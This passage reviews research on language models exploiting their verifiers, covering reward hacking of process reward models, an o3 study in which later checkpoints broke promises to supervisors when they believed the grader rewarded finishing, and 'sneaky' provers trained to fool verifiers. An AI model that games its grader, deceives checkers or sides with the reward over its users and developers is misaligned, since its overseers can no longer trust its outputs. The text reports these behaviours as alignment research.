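Process reward models can also reward the wording of a step more than its logic. When researchers rephrased the answers of a generator trained against one of these verifiers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. In a separate experiment that used a process reward model's score as the reward for whole answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Testing the verifier beforehand may not reveal the problem. One process reward model resisted a direct search for inputs that would fool it but still failed in training.

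A short training run may not reveal whether a generator will learn to exploit its judge. In an experiment that gave judges eight deliberate biases, generators learned to exploit six, but this took from 68 to 478 steps. Measurements of true quality can fail too, since generators trained against judges that reason before answering produced text that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

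Training a judge to reject inputs it wrongly accepted helps only partly. In the experiment with empty answers, this cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But another search then found new inputs that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

### Models that side with their grader

A generator can exploit a verifier without any concept of it, because training makes accepted answers more common, whatever the reason they were accepted. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

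A model that aims to satisfy its grader will behave identically to one that aims to do what its developers want whenever the grader and developers agree. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues gave the models false beliefs in which the grader and developers wanted different things. They finetuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

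Each copy then did coding tasks that forced it to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the disagreement was about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it follow the grader more, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

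These results apply to coding tasks and to models without safety training, and the experiment did not use a small verifier. But they are a reason to be cautious about the finding that a generator's size hardly matters. Neither generator in the 2022 experiment was likely to reason about its reward model, and a generator that does might find a small verifier's weaknesses much faster.

### Stopping early

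The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It reduced the generator's drift but did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift, although they caution that this could depend on the training settings.

Knowing when to stop training is hard because the verifier's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second verifier. The generator writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the checklist. The two probabilities move closer together as the generator learns to meet the checklist's requirements without seeing it. With the weak verifier, the probabilities stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked.

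For the medical generators with 7 and 14 billion parameters, this signal picked the checkpoint that the panel scored highest. For the 32-billion-parameter generator, it picked one 75 steps earlier. But the benefit was small on the panel's measure, because the checkpoint with the highest training score was at most 1.8% below the best one. Stopping early also cannot improve a generator beyond the point where its verifier stops being useful.

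### Refreshing the verifier

To improve further, the generator needs a verifier that has learned from the generator's new answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a cycle of three steps:

1. Train the generator on the verifier's scores until an expert's scores stop improving.
2. Have the expert comment on and grade a sample of the generator's latest answers.
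3. Update the verifier with those comments and grades, then continue training.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both experiments, the verifier started as a copy of the generator, so neither tests a small verifier.

The table shows the improvement in the expert's score as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades. The finetuned verifiers were updated at fixed intervals rather than in response to over-optimisation.

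| Verifier | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8 | 39 |
| Updated by rewriting its grading instructions | 35 | 35 |
| Updated by finetuning, fewer expert labels | about 80 | 100 |
| Updated by finetuning, more expert labels | 100 | 100 |

Finetuning achieved the full improvement with a third of the expert labels for stories and a tenth for research plans. Rewriting the instructions used far fewer labels, but most of its benefit came in the first round, and for Haiku it was no better than leaving the verifier unchanged. The timing of the rewriting matters, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

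A verifier trained only to predict the expert's numerical grade became a poor guide within 200 steps of every update, while one trained to write the expert's comments before grading stayed useful much longer. But discriminative verifiers were more robust to simple tricks, so neither form seems safer in general.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the verifier. If each new verifier is as good as the last, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the true score. Since β is higher for small verifiers, the formula implies that they would benefit most. But the disappointing later rounds with rewritten instructions suggest that the assumption of equally good verifiers may be too optimistic.

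The verifier may also have to be refreshed very often. In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues replaced their deliberately faulty checkers with a perfect one for some training steps. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

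### Combining verifiers

Using several verifiers should make exploitation harder, because a bad answer then has to score well on more than one. Weaver's combination of 33 verifiers worked well for choosing among finished answers, but its generator was not trained against them. If the verifiers share a weakness, a generator trained with reinforcement learning can still learn to exploit it.

*Checking the Checkers* describes two attempts to correct for such shared mistakes. One beat a plain majority vote of judges on most benchmarks and blocked two known kinds of meaningless answer. The other closed at most 11% of the gap between real judges and judges that make independent mistakes. Neither has been tested in reinforcement learning.

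In training, one system combines final-answer checking with a process reward model, which it uses only when all of the generator's answers to a problem are wrong and checking final answers would teach the generator nothing. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of verifier supplied the whole reward.

### Prover-verifier games

A generator can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, the generator is the "prover" and practises both honest explanation and deception. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school maths problems from GSM8K and similar synthetic problems. The prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. OpenAI did not publish their parameter counts.

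In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the answer key and solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier to write correct solutions that score highly in its helpful role, and wrong solutions that score highly in its sneaky role. The next round trains a new verifier, with the latest deceptive solutions added to its training data.

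The reward depends on how far a solution's score exceeds the average for its problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets a reward of 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover gets −0.8 for a correct solution and 0.8 for a wrong one. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores at or below the average.

An alternative reward prioritised adherence to the assigned role, giving a fixed penalty to any correct solution from the sneaky prover and any incorrect one from the helpful prover. This worked worse, probably because solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style. The verifier could then identify wrong solutions by their style, without learning to check the reasoning.

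The deceptions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly found that Shawna was 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and reached 75.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive them. After the first round, none of these provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some of them until the fourth round.

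The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that other training settings would have fixed both failures.

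OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check, by giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one. When a prover was trained only for correct final answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did on less optimised solutions. When provers were trained with the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct.

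The game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The comparison is not entirely fair to the simpler method, which might also have produced a readable but less accurate model if they had stopped training earlier.

People also seemed to find deceptive solutions from later rounds harder to detect, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

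Kirchner and colleagues also tested refreshing the verifier without the two roles. They rewarded the prover only for a high score, stopped training it when its accuracy fell below 20%, and added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Over-optimisation generally came later in each new round. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most, and those with 1/1,000 or less benefited less. So the prediction that refreshing helps smaller verifiers more does not seem to hold below a certain size.

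The game requires known correct answers during training, and the experiment used only easy maths problems. It is therefore unclear whether the verifier would stay reliable on harder subjects where nobody knows the answers.

Kim and Lee (2026) propose in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's solution into a form that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division, partly because training a model to make its reasoning look good might teach it to hide its intentions. A clear translation can help a verifier judge whether an answer is right, but it may not show how the solver reached that answer.
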